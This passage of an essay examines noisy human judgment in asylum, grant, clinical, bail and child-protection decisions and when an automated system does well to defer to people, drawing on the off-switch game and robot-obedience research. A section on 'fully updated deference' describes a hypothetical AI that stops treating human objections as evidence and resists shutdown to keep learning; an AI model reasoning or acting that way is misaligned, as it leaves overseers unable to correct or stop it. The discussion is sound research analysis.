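Variation between people can be far larger. American law sets a standard for asylum, a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, but someone still has to judge whether a fear is well founded and whether the applicant is telling the truth. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed hundreds of thousands of such decisions in *Refugee Roulette*. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The court allocated cases without regard to their merits, so the two judges should have received similar ones. If they did, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 applicants.

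In one regional asylum office, officers' approval rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. The comparison included officers with as few as 25 cases, so luck could explain some of the unusual rates. But luck cannot explain why one officer refused all 273 of his or her Chinese applicants when the office's average approval rate was 15 per cent.

Other offices were much more uniform. The researchers counted officers whose approval rate was more than 50 per cent above or below their office's average for the main refugee-producing countries. The most uniform office had one such officer among 64, and the least uniform had 27 among 53. This measure makes offices with high approval rates look more uniform, because an officer has less room to exceed a high average. Yet two offices with similar averages, of 35 and 38 per cent, also differed sharply, with 6 per cent of officers outside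 the 50 per cent range in one and 35 per cent in the other. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training, supervisors' reviews and quality checks could well explain why some offices were uniform. If they are right, an organisation can reduce noise even where nobody can write a rule that decides the cases.

Uniform approval rates are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, though, because two officers who each approve 35 of the same 100 applicants might pick entirely different people. For the same reason, a quota would make the statistics look fairer without making the decisions fairer, and the researchers do not recommend one. The law professor Stephen Legomsky went further in his response to the study, cautioning against drastic remedies and arguing that unequal outcomes sometimes have to be accepted, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum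 system*. Unequal outcomes are easier to accept when the alternative is a crude rule than when it is better training.

### What a panel can fix

The charity could ask several caseworkers to vote on each file. Some illustrative arithmetic shows what this would achieve. Suppose each caseworker has a settled answer to every file and gives it 85 per cent of the time, which is close to what Boerstler and colleagues found for divisive cases. Two caseworkers with the same settled answers agree when both give that answer or both depart from it:

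0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

They agree on only 74.5 per cent of files, even though they have the same principles. If they had opposite settled answers on a fifth of the files, they would agree on 64.7 per cent. A director who saw them disagree on about 35 files in 100 might suspect a clash of values, but they would disagree on about 25 without one.

Voting removes much of this noise. With three caseworkers who judge independently, the majority gives the settled answer if all three do or if exactly two do:

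0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

| Who decides | Gives the settled answer (each worker 85% steady) | Gives the settled answer (each worker 55% steady) | Decides correctly if the shared settled answer is wrong (each worker 85% steady) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 85% | 55% | 15% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 57.5% | 6.1% |
| Majority of five | 97.3% | 59.3% | 2.7% |

Voting does not correct a shared bias, and it makes the resulting errors more consistent. If every caseworker is wrongly inclined to reject childless applicants, a caseworker deciding alone will sometimes approve one by accident, but a panel of five deciding by vote almost never will.

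The 55 per cent column matters because the caseworkers get the doubtful files. If each caseworker is close to evenly torn, a panel of five is barely more consistent than one person. The calculation also assumes that they judge separately. Caseworkers who discuss a file first, or who learned the job from the same person, will tend to depart from their settled answers together, so combining their votes will improve consistency less. The charity also has to decide whose verdicts to combine before it can count votes.

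### Do verdicts about values get feedback?

Consistency would matter more if there were reason to think the judgments were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters who relied on it successfully. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

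Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infections produce early signs and an experienced nurse has seen many sick infants and learned what happened to them. Some nurses could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. Stock-picking fails the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he caused the infections he predicted.

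They warn that the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. They also cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise in livestock judges but poor performance in court judges.

The caseworker's decision is partly a prediction, for instance that a woman will lose her flat without the grant. The caseworker could get feedback on these predictions if the charity phoned refused applicants six months later. At present she hears mostly from people who received grants. When they keep their homes, she may credit her judgment even though some would have kept them anyway, which puts her in a position a little like the doctor's.

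Her verdict also rests partly on a value judgment, such as whether losing a flat is worse than missing a father's death, and it is hard to see what later event could show that she was wrong about that. Colleagues can object, the trustees can overrule her and applicants can appeal, but whether this counts as feedback depends on what makes a verdict right. If "exceptional" means whatever the trustees meant by it, she learns the standard from their corrections. Otherwise she may only learn to agree with them.

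Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers often have to identify experts by asking their peers, but they also want evidence that the peers' consensus reflects objective success. The charity could collect such evidence for predictions about eviction, but there may be none for pure valuations. Kahneman and Klein's account may not fit valuations anyway, because it holds that valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert cannot specify them. McDowell doubts that anyone could specify such cues for kindness.

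### Are language models any steadier?

A language model with no rule for "exceptional" is in much the same position as the caseworker, but it is easier to retest. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models' verdicts on identical text varied in 4 to 13 per cent of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about what repetition alone would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. As with the kidney choices, most of the instability was in the ambiguous cases.

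The way the researchers asked the question mattered most. They tried variations such as requesting the explanation before the verdict, and verdicts under their structured formats agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. A charity that used such a model could therefore get different decisions if it redesigned a form.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of options affects a model's judgments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order flipped 14.3 per cent of a model's verdicts on highly ambiguous dilemmas. Training the model on moral arguments that it had scored itself cut this to 6.6 per cent, but its judgment did not improve to match. On another test, it sided with whichever party was telling the story 45.3 per cent of the time before training and 44.0 per cent after. *ABHBench* (2026) found no significant order effects in most of the models it tested. The exceptions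 were two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, which showed them in about 9 per cent of scenarios.

These figures overlap with the 6 to 20 per cent for people choosing between kidney patients, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In the Reddit test, models chose among five verdicts on unchanged text, whereas people chose between two patients whose details had moved around the screen. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order and wording also shift human moral judgments, and says it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. Inconsistency alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer either the caseworker or a model.

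Repeating a model's judgment is much cheaper than hiring a panel, but it may achieve much less. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three freely downloadable models three times each on the same material. Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases when it chose between two chatbots' replies or called a tie. It also judged whether summaries were faithful to an article, a task with known answers, and scored 79.4 per cent on an average run and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. If its errors had been independent from run to run, the vote should have scored roughly 89 per cent.

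Most of the model's errors evidently recurred. Turning off the random element in its output, so that it always gave the same rating, left the score at 79.2 per cent. A charity that replaced twenty caseworkers with one such model would end the differences between caseworkers' decisions, but if the model wrongly refused an applicant, asking it again would seldom help.

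## If a system can learn people's verdicts, why ask them?

The language models in those tests had only their general training. The charity could instead train a model on its caseworker's past verdicts and use it to predict her decisions on new files. The model would not need the definition of "exceptional hardship" that she cannot supply. If it predicts her decisions well, the charity has little obvious reason to keep asking her. In a long line of research, such models have even done better than the people they imitated.

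### The clinicians and their models

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' judgments of the same 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic the profile looked. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against it.

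He then used linear regression to model each psychologist, finding the weights for the 11 scores that brought their weighted sum as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings. Goldberg used the diagnoses only after building the models, to see whether the psychologist's ratings or the model's matched the diagnoses more closely. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28 on average, and their models' ratings at .31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

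That is a small difference, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. The psychologists had believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. They may have been right about the patterns, but adding up the scores with their own weights was more accurate than looking for the patterns case by case.

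### Why removing noise helps

Suppose the caseworker gives each file a hardship score out of 100. She usually adds points for debts, children and a threatened eviction. She also scores some files a few points low because she is tired, and others high because the previous applicant was much better off. These errors have nothing to do with the applicant's debts, children or housing, so they roughly cancel over several hundred files, and the regression recovers the weights she usually gives to each feature. The model then applies those weights to every file, including the ones she read when she was tired. Without her random errors, it is more accurate than she was.

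The model also discards something that may be valuable. She might realise that a modest debt is a disaster if it falls due the day before the rent. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it gives the debt the same weight whatever else is in the file, so the regression treats her insight as one more error. Whether the model beats her depends on which loss is larger, her inconsistency or its crudeness. Goldberg took the comparison from an equation that other psychologists had developed:

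person's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

*G* measures how closely the person's weighted sum matches the best possible one. *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the right answer, and *Rₛ* is how well the person's own weighted sum predicts her judgments. *C* is the correlation between the part of her judgments that her weighted sum doesn't predict and the part of the right answer that the best weighted sum doesn't predict.

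For the average psychologist, *G* was .68, *Rₑ* was .46, *Rₛ* was .77 and *C* was .08. The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or .31. Applying the same weights inconsistently lowers the psychologist's accuracy by .07, to .24. Insight beyond the weights raises it by only about .05, to .29, which matches the reported .28 apart from rounding.

If this explanation is correct, modelling should not help once the noise is gone. Goldberg tested this by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated with the diagnoses at .35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. A charity with a large panel may therefore do better with the panel than with a model of one caseworker. But every panel member has to read every file, whereas a model takes almost no work to run once it is built.

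The linear models also missed some systematic patterns in the clinicians' judgments. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the same data and found that models that accounted for the spread of scores within a profile fitted the judgments better than the linear model did. This strengthens the challenge to deferral, because a more flexible system could learn those patterns too. Spangher and colleagues' full model, which learned directly from texts and verdicts, is one such system.

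### How far does the result extend?

Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines 78 papers covering 259 judgment settings and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's accuracy was .55, and the accuracy of models of their judgments was .64.

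Putting their averages into the equation also gives a rough estimate of how much insight a person would need to beat the model. With *G* at .81, *Rₑ* at .79 and *Rₛ* at .80, the person matches the model only if *C* reaches about .35, and its average was .05. *C* was higher, at .13, where people had to find or assess the relevant facts themselves instead of receiving them from the experimenter. Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their models.

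In his review *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), the economist Colin Camerer concluded that modelling people's judgments improves them slightly in almost any realistic task. He therefore thought people could use the method with confidence even where the right answers are missing or vague, as they are for "exceptional hardship". But the studies that support the method had some outcome or rating to serve as the right answer. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models outperformed people overall, but had more success where the right answer was objective than where it was subjective or a test score.

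Camerer's conclusion also assumes that the person's weights lead roughly to a right answer. A model of the caseworkers will keep any bias they all share, a warning Goldberg quotes from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser. And if the caseworker has no criterion at all, her verdicts contain nothing useful once the noise is removed.

The charity would also have to decide whose verdicts to train on. Goldberg's best model reached .43, close to the .46 that the best possible weights achieved, but nobody could have identified that model without the diagnoses. How well a psychologist's ratings fitted a weighted sum was unrelated to accuracy, and agreement with the group was not a reliable guide either.

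The models' success may owe little to the judges' fine sense of how much each feature matters. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights outperformed real judges, provided that each feature counted in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives an example from university admissions. An equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of an applicant's college correlated at .48 with the ratings that staff later gave the students, while the admissions committee's judgments correlated at .19. People still have to supply the list of features and the direction in which each one counts. That is easy for grades. For hardship, drawing up the list may take most of the effort, since somebody has to notice that a dying father belongs on it.

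### What a system gains by asking

Goldberg asked who judges better. A system that could act alone faces a slightly different question, whether it is worth asking a person about the case at hand. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it. The game assumes that the human knows roughly what she wants but cannot write it down correctly, which makes it a model of deferring to people who cannot state their own criteria.

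A perfectly rational human allows the robot's action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Since the robot's only objective is to do what is good for her, letting her decide is never worse for it than acting alone. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both outcomes, because her decision then provides information the robot lacks.

The same reasoning applies to a single grant. Suppose paying a deserving applicant earns 10 points, paying an undeserving one loses 10 because somebody else needed the money more, and refusing earns 0. The table shows the expected points when the system is 60 or 90 per cent sure that the applicant deserves the grant.

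| What the system does | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking | 2 | 8 |
| Refuses without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Asks someone who is always right | 6 | 9 |
| Asks someone who is right 85% of the time | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Asks someone who answers at random | 1 | 4 |

If the system is *p* sure that the grant is deserved and the caseworker is right with probability *a*, paying is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and asking is worth 10 × (*a* + *p* − 1). So with equal stakes, asking is better exactly when *a* is greater than *p*, meaning she is more likely than the system to be right about this file. When the system is 60 per cent sure, asking her more than doubles the expected value, but when it is 90 per cent sure, asking her lowers it.

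The bottom row shows the caseworker with no criterion, whose answers are independent of the applicant's hardship. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who presses the off switch at random to lightning. A robot can learn nothing from a random press and has no reason to defer to it. In their other example, the human has a view, but not a useful one. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery already has the right goal, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

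My table's equal stakes are a simplification that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not make.

 In their version, the human errs most often when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that

gain from asking = *σ*² × (human's responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely a person becomes to allow an action as its value to her rises. Asking her helps when the robot is very uncertain and she is responsive. It stops helping when the robot has a strong view and she often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve used for the robot's beliefs and the pattern assumed for human error as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern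 of error.

A designer cannot get the benefits of deferral simply by making a system more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system with more doubt than its evidence warrants asks more readily but achieves less. A system with too little doubt is hard to correct.

### Obeying and inferring

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is final. A system could instead treat that decision as evidence. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure that an applicant deserves a grant, and the caseworker, who is right 85 per cent of the time, says no. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he deserves it falls to about 61 per cent, so the system should still pay. If the system had started at 60 per cent, her refusal would have lowered the chance to 21 per cent, and the system should have refused.

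In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a human wants from her orders instead of simply obeying them. The human knows what she wants and gives an order at each step, but sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of the outcome, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. The more she errs, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

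This is Goldberg's result in another setting. The robot acts on what the person usually wants and disregards her slips. Over time, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones.

But the proof assumes that the robot's model of human preferences is correct, and Milli and colleagues think it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Some mistakes do little or no harm. One common way of estimating a person's preferences leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how erratic she is. In simulations, a robot whose model included extra features she didn't care about obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model lacked features she did care about obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

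Suppose the charity's model has data on income, debts and number of children, and assumes that need falls with income and rises with the other two. The caseworker chooses a man with a higher income, smaller debts and no children over a woman who is worse off by all three measures. No set of weights consistent with those assumptions can produce this choice. Either the caseworker made a mistake, or something matters to her that the model has no data on, such as the man's dying father. If the model treats the choice as a mistake, it will overrule her, and if similar cases keep coming up, it will do so repeatedly even when she is right.

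Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys at first and checks how often it can find preferences that would explain each order taken by itself. With enough features, it should nearly always find some. If it often cannot, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, a robot that used ten orders for this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test detects missing features only when some orders look inexplicable to the robot. If the caseworker's real reason coincides with large debts in most files, the model will explain her choices well enough and still be wrong about the exceptions.

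Milli and colleagues also assume that a person's errors are random departures from what she really wants, though they acknowledge that real people don't err this way. A robot that watched a prejudiced caseworker would infer that she valued the things her prejudice favoured, and nothing in her orders would correct that inference.

### When the system expects to learn nothing more

On this theory, a system defers because it expects to learn something from a person's decision. This leads to the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as a reply by MIRI, the research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which includes the off-switch game.

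A system that is uncertain what people want, and believes that their behaviour is good evidence about it, has a reason to let them correct it. But it can do even better by observing them to learn what they want and then pursuing it directly. Once it has learned all that it expects to learn, it no longer treats their objections as new information. It will treat an attempt to stop it much as the robot in Milli and colleagues' work treats a mistaken order. A system that can foresee this may even resist being switched off earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

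This would be harmless if the system were sure to arrive at the right answer. But it could learn everything its model allows and still be wrong, because nobody knew how to build a model that contained the right answer. The 2022 essay gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it might well ask, but the answer won't stop it making paperclips.

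Trying to keep the system uncertain for ever would not make it keep deferring to people. If their behaviour can reduce its uncertainty, it will eventually learn all it can from them and then act on its best guess. If not, it learns nothing from their decisions, so it never has a reason to defer and acts on its best guess from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide.

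The charity's software is unlikely to resist being switched off, but its director could reason in the same way. Once the model predicts the caseworker's verdicts well and new ones no longer change its weights, she might conclude that there is no point in asking for more. But the model may only have finished learning from the features it has, and it could still lack the ones that matter. Standards also change. The kidney-allocation models of people with unstable preferences tended to get worse over time, and a model of the caseworker could too if benefits were cut or rents rose.

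### Dividing the files between them

Even a model that beats the caseworker overall may do badly on some kinds of file. Suppose she is right 85 per cent of the time, whatever the file. The model is right about 95 per cent of ordinary files but only 50 per cent of unusual ones, where it has few past verdicts to learn from. If a proportion *u* of the files are unusual, then:

model alone = 0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.50 × *u*

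unusual files referred to her = 0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.85 × *u*

| Unusual files | Model alone | Caseworker alone | Model, with every unusual file referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.75% | 85% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 85% | 94% |
| 20% | 86% | 85% | 93% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 85% | 92% |

If 10 per cent of files are unusual, replacing the caseworker entirely with the model would raise accuracy from 85 to 90.5 per cent. Referring the unusual files to her would raise it to 94 per cent, because out of 1,000 files the model would get 50 of the 100 unusual ones wrong and she would get 15 wrong. She would read only one file in ten. The model alone is more accurate than the caseworker alone until about 22 per cent of files are unusual.

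So the charity learns very little about whether to defer from knowing that a model beats a person on average. It needs to know which of them is better on the files it would refer. The 94 per cent figure also depends on the system recognising every unusual file and referring no others, which won't happen with a real trigger.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a smaller gain of the same kind at Google DeepMind. Their AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models and judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of human raters. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI scored 60.5 per cent and the human majority 71.3 per cent. Sending only those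 sentences to people brought overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best for the combination on these same sentences, so the figure may make it look slightly better than it is. The AI was also checking facts rather than modelling the raters. Still, the result shows a weakness in the charity example, because the sentences that were hard for the AI were also harder for people. If the caseworker were right about only 70 per cent of unusual files, referring them to her would give 92.5 per cent instead of 94. If she were right about fewer than 50 per cent, the charity would do better not to ask her.

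### One inarticulate judge in place of another

A model of the caseworker does not supply the missing definition. Goldberg's models come closest, since anyone can read their 11 weights, but he thought such models were better suited to predicting clinicians' judgments than to explaining how clinicians reached them. A large weight on debt shows that the caseworker's verdicts vary with debt, but not that debt was her reason or that it should have been.

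A system flexible enough to handle letters and case histories would be even harder to interpret. Spangher and colleagues' full model, for instance, came with no statement of what it had learned. If the system is a language model, the director can ask it to explain a refusal and will probably get a fluent answer. She would then have to find out whether the explanation had anything to do with the refusal, as she would with the caseworker's.

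This weakens the argument against asking people. If having no rule disqualifies the caseworker, it disqualifies the model too, and if a good record is enough to justify using the model, it is enough to justify asking her. The choice then depends on what each gets right and how easily the charity can find out. The model is easier to check, because the director can change one detail in thousands of files and see which verdicts change, a test no caseworker would sit through. But a fault in the model affects every applicant it assesses, while a caseworker's fault affects only her own applicants.

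The charity will still need her verdicts on some ordinary files to tell whether the model has drifted from current standards. Using her verdicts as a check isn't quite deferring to her. She is wrong more often than the model on ordinary files, so if accuracy is all that matters, the charity should record her answer but follow the model's. Her answer should decide a case only where she is more likely than the model to be right, unless she is entitled to decide for some other reason. On the unusual files, whether she is more likely to be right will often depend on whether she can find out something about the applicant that the model wasn't given.

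## What does the person know about the case that the system does not?

So far the caseworker and the system have mostly worked from the same file, but she may know things the file leaves out. She has spoken to the applicant on the phone and heard how short of breath he was. She knows his landlord changed the locks on another tenant last winter. Neither fact helps her define "exceptional hardship". She might understand the standard no better than the system does and still reach a better verdict, because she has more facts to apply it to.

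This affects what the system should ask her for. If she can report that the landlord has locked out a tenant before, the system could use that fact to decide the case itself. A fact also has advantages over a verdict because the charity can check it and the applicant can dispute it. The system needs her verdict only for what she notices but cannot list, such as something in the man's voice that makes her think he is worse off than he admits.

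### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, which does not include broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data used to build it.

A broken leg is easy to put into words, so the example supports asking people for facts more than asking them for verdicts. But no form can ask about every such fact in advance. The charity could add a box for "anything else we should know", but a formula with fixed weights cannot use what people write there. A language model could, though the charity would have to check how much an unusual fact changed the model's verdicts. The caseworker may also need to hear the whole story before she realises that one detail matters,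 and by then she has done most of the work of reaching a verdict.

People who are free to override a formula also tend to see exceptions that aren't real. In a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who departed from a formula were wrong more often than they were right. Before the charity relies on the caseworker's exceptions, it needs a way to check whether she has information that the system lacks.

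### Swapping the verdicts

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this that does not require the expert to explain anything. Suppose the charity's fund is empty for several months. The caseworker still reads every application and predicts whether the applicant will be evicted, and the charity later finds out who was evicted. The test then proceeds as follows.

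1. It finds pairs of applicants whose recorded details match, such as two people with the same income, debts and number of children.
2. It tosses a coin for each pair. On heads, it swaps the caseworker's two predictions, so that each applicant gets the one she made for the other.
3. It counts the errors in this altered set of predictions and compares them with the errors she really made.
4. It repeats the coin tosses a thousand times and works out how often the altered predictions did as well as hers.

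If she is using only the recorded details, any difference between her predictions for two matching applicants is arbitrary, and swapping them should help as often as it hurts. If the swapped predictions are nearly always worse, she must have had some other information. In symbols, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | *X*

which means that once the charity knows the recorded details *X*, her prediction Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y.

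Most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged if she made the same prediction for both applicants or if both had the same outcome. In the remaining pairs, she was either right about both people or wrong about both. Suppose there are six such pairs and she was right in five. Someone guessing by coin toss would be right in all six pairs in 1 of the 64 possible sequences, and in exactly five pairs in 6 of them. The test settles ties at random, so those 6 sequences count as half, and the chance of doing as well by luck is 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent. That is suggestive, but not enough to rule out luck by the usual 5 per cent standard.

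Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who went to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score combines nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

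| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Those scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Those scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than a simple cut-off would have, mainly because they admitted many people who turned out not to need it. But the most accurate cut-off would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who did need admission, so few hospitals would want it. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. A split like that would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors knew something that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could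 have learned.

The test does not show what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning drugs as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out and a patient's records may not list them. A doctor can ask the patient about them. If the drugs explained the whole result, the hospital could add a question about them to the score and would no longer need the doctor's verdict to account for them.

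Repeating the test could help separate what people can report from what they cannot. The charity would ask the caseworker to write down every extra fact she noticed, add those facts to the recorded details, and match the applicants again. If her real predictions still beat the swapped ones, she is picking up something she did not list, and her verdict is worth having even when the system has all the facts she wrote down. The charity would need many more files, because each added fact makes matching pairs harder to find.

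Passing the test shows knowledge of the case rather than skill with the criterion. Goldberg's psychologists could not have passed it, because they saw the same 11 scores as the models and, however well they read them, had no basis for judging two identical profiles differently. Alur and colleagues note that researchers can also match cases on an algorithm's prediction rather than its inputs. An expert could pass that version either by knowing more about the case or by reading the same inputs better.

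The test also needs a measurable outcome, such as an eviction, so it cannot check the caseworker's value judgments. A cue can improve her predictions and still be illegitimate. If she predicts better because she can guess an applicant's ethnicity from his voice, she will pass the test, but the trustees will still want her to stop using that cue.

I made the fund run out of money because decisions can change the outcomes that the test uses. *Discretion in the Loop*, a later adaptation of the test to college advisers, deals with this problem directly.

 

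*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) replaces the expert's predictions with the advisers' actions, and points out that the test alone can no longer establish expertise when those actions may affect what happens to the student. Grants raise the same problem. If the caseworker gives a grant to one of two matching applicants and only that one keeps his flat, she may have known something about him, or the grant may have helped him keep it.

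### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

A person who passes the test can have useful information and still make more mistakes than she corrects, so passing does not mean that she should be free to overrule a system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the net effect of overruling an algorithm for 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. In deciding whom to release before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm recommended release or detention from facts such as age and previous arrests. The judges overruled 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

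A judge who releases fewer people can expect less misconduct among them, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. But nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the results of judges who released almost everyone as a good indication of how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

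About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges would have done better to release the same number of defendants at random. About 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, though given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about one in five. Luck does not seem to explain the differences, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

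The better judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and overruled the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic clearly mattered. Angelova and colleagues also trained models to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs, and the two models performed almost identically, which showed that the groups used those inputs in much the same way. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they made good use of information the model lacked.

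The weaker judges had extra information too, but it often misled them. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

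A judge can name those last three, and the researchers suggest that training could teach other judges to attend to them. But training might not pass on everything. When the researchers coded the additional details in the reports that judges received, the better judges' use of those details explained almost none of their 1.5-point advantage over the algorithm. These judges may have combined the details in ways that the coding missed. They were also more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions on release, and if those conditions kept people out of trouble, part of their advantage came from the conditions rather than from knowing more about the defendants.

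### Child protection

Social workers who answer calls about possible child abuse often have information that bail judges lack, because the caller has just given it to them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies such workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced software that gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past. Because of a fault, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, often entering a zero where the records contained something. Until someone discovered the fault, workers were deciding whom to investigate with a score that was sometimes wrong.

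The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes without knowing that it is faulty. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the one the software should have produced, so the result doesn't show that workers would improve on a correctly calculated score. The workers could also look up the family's records themselves, so part of their advantage may have been access to an undamaged copy of the system's data.

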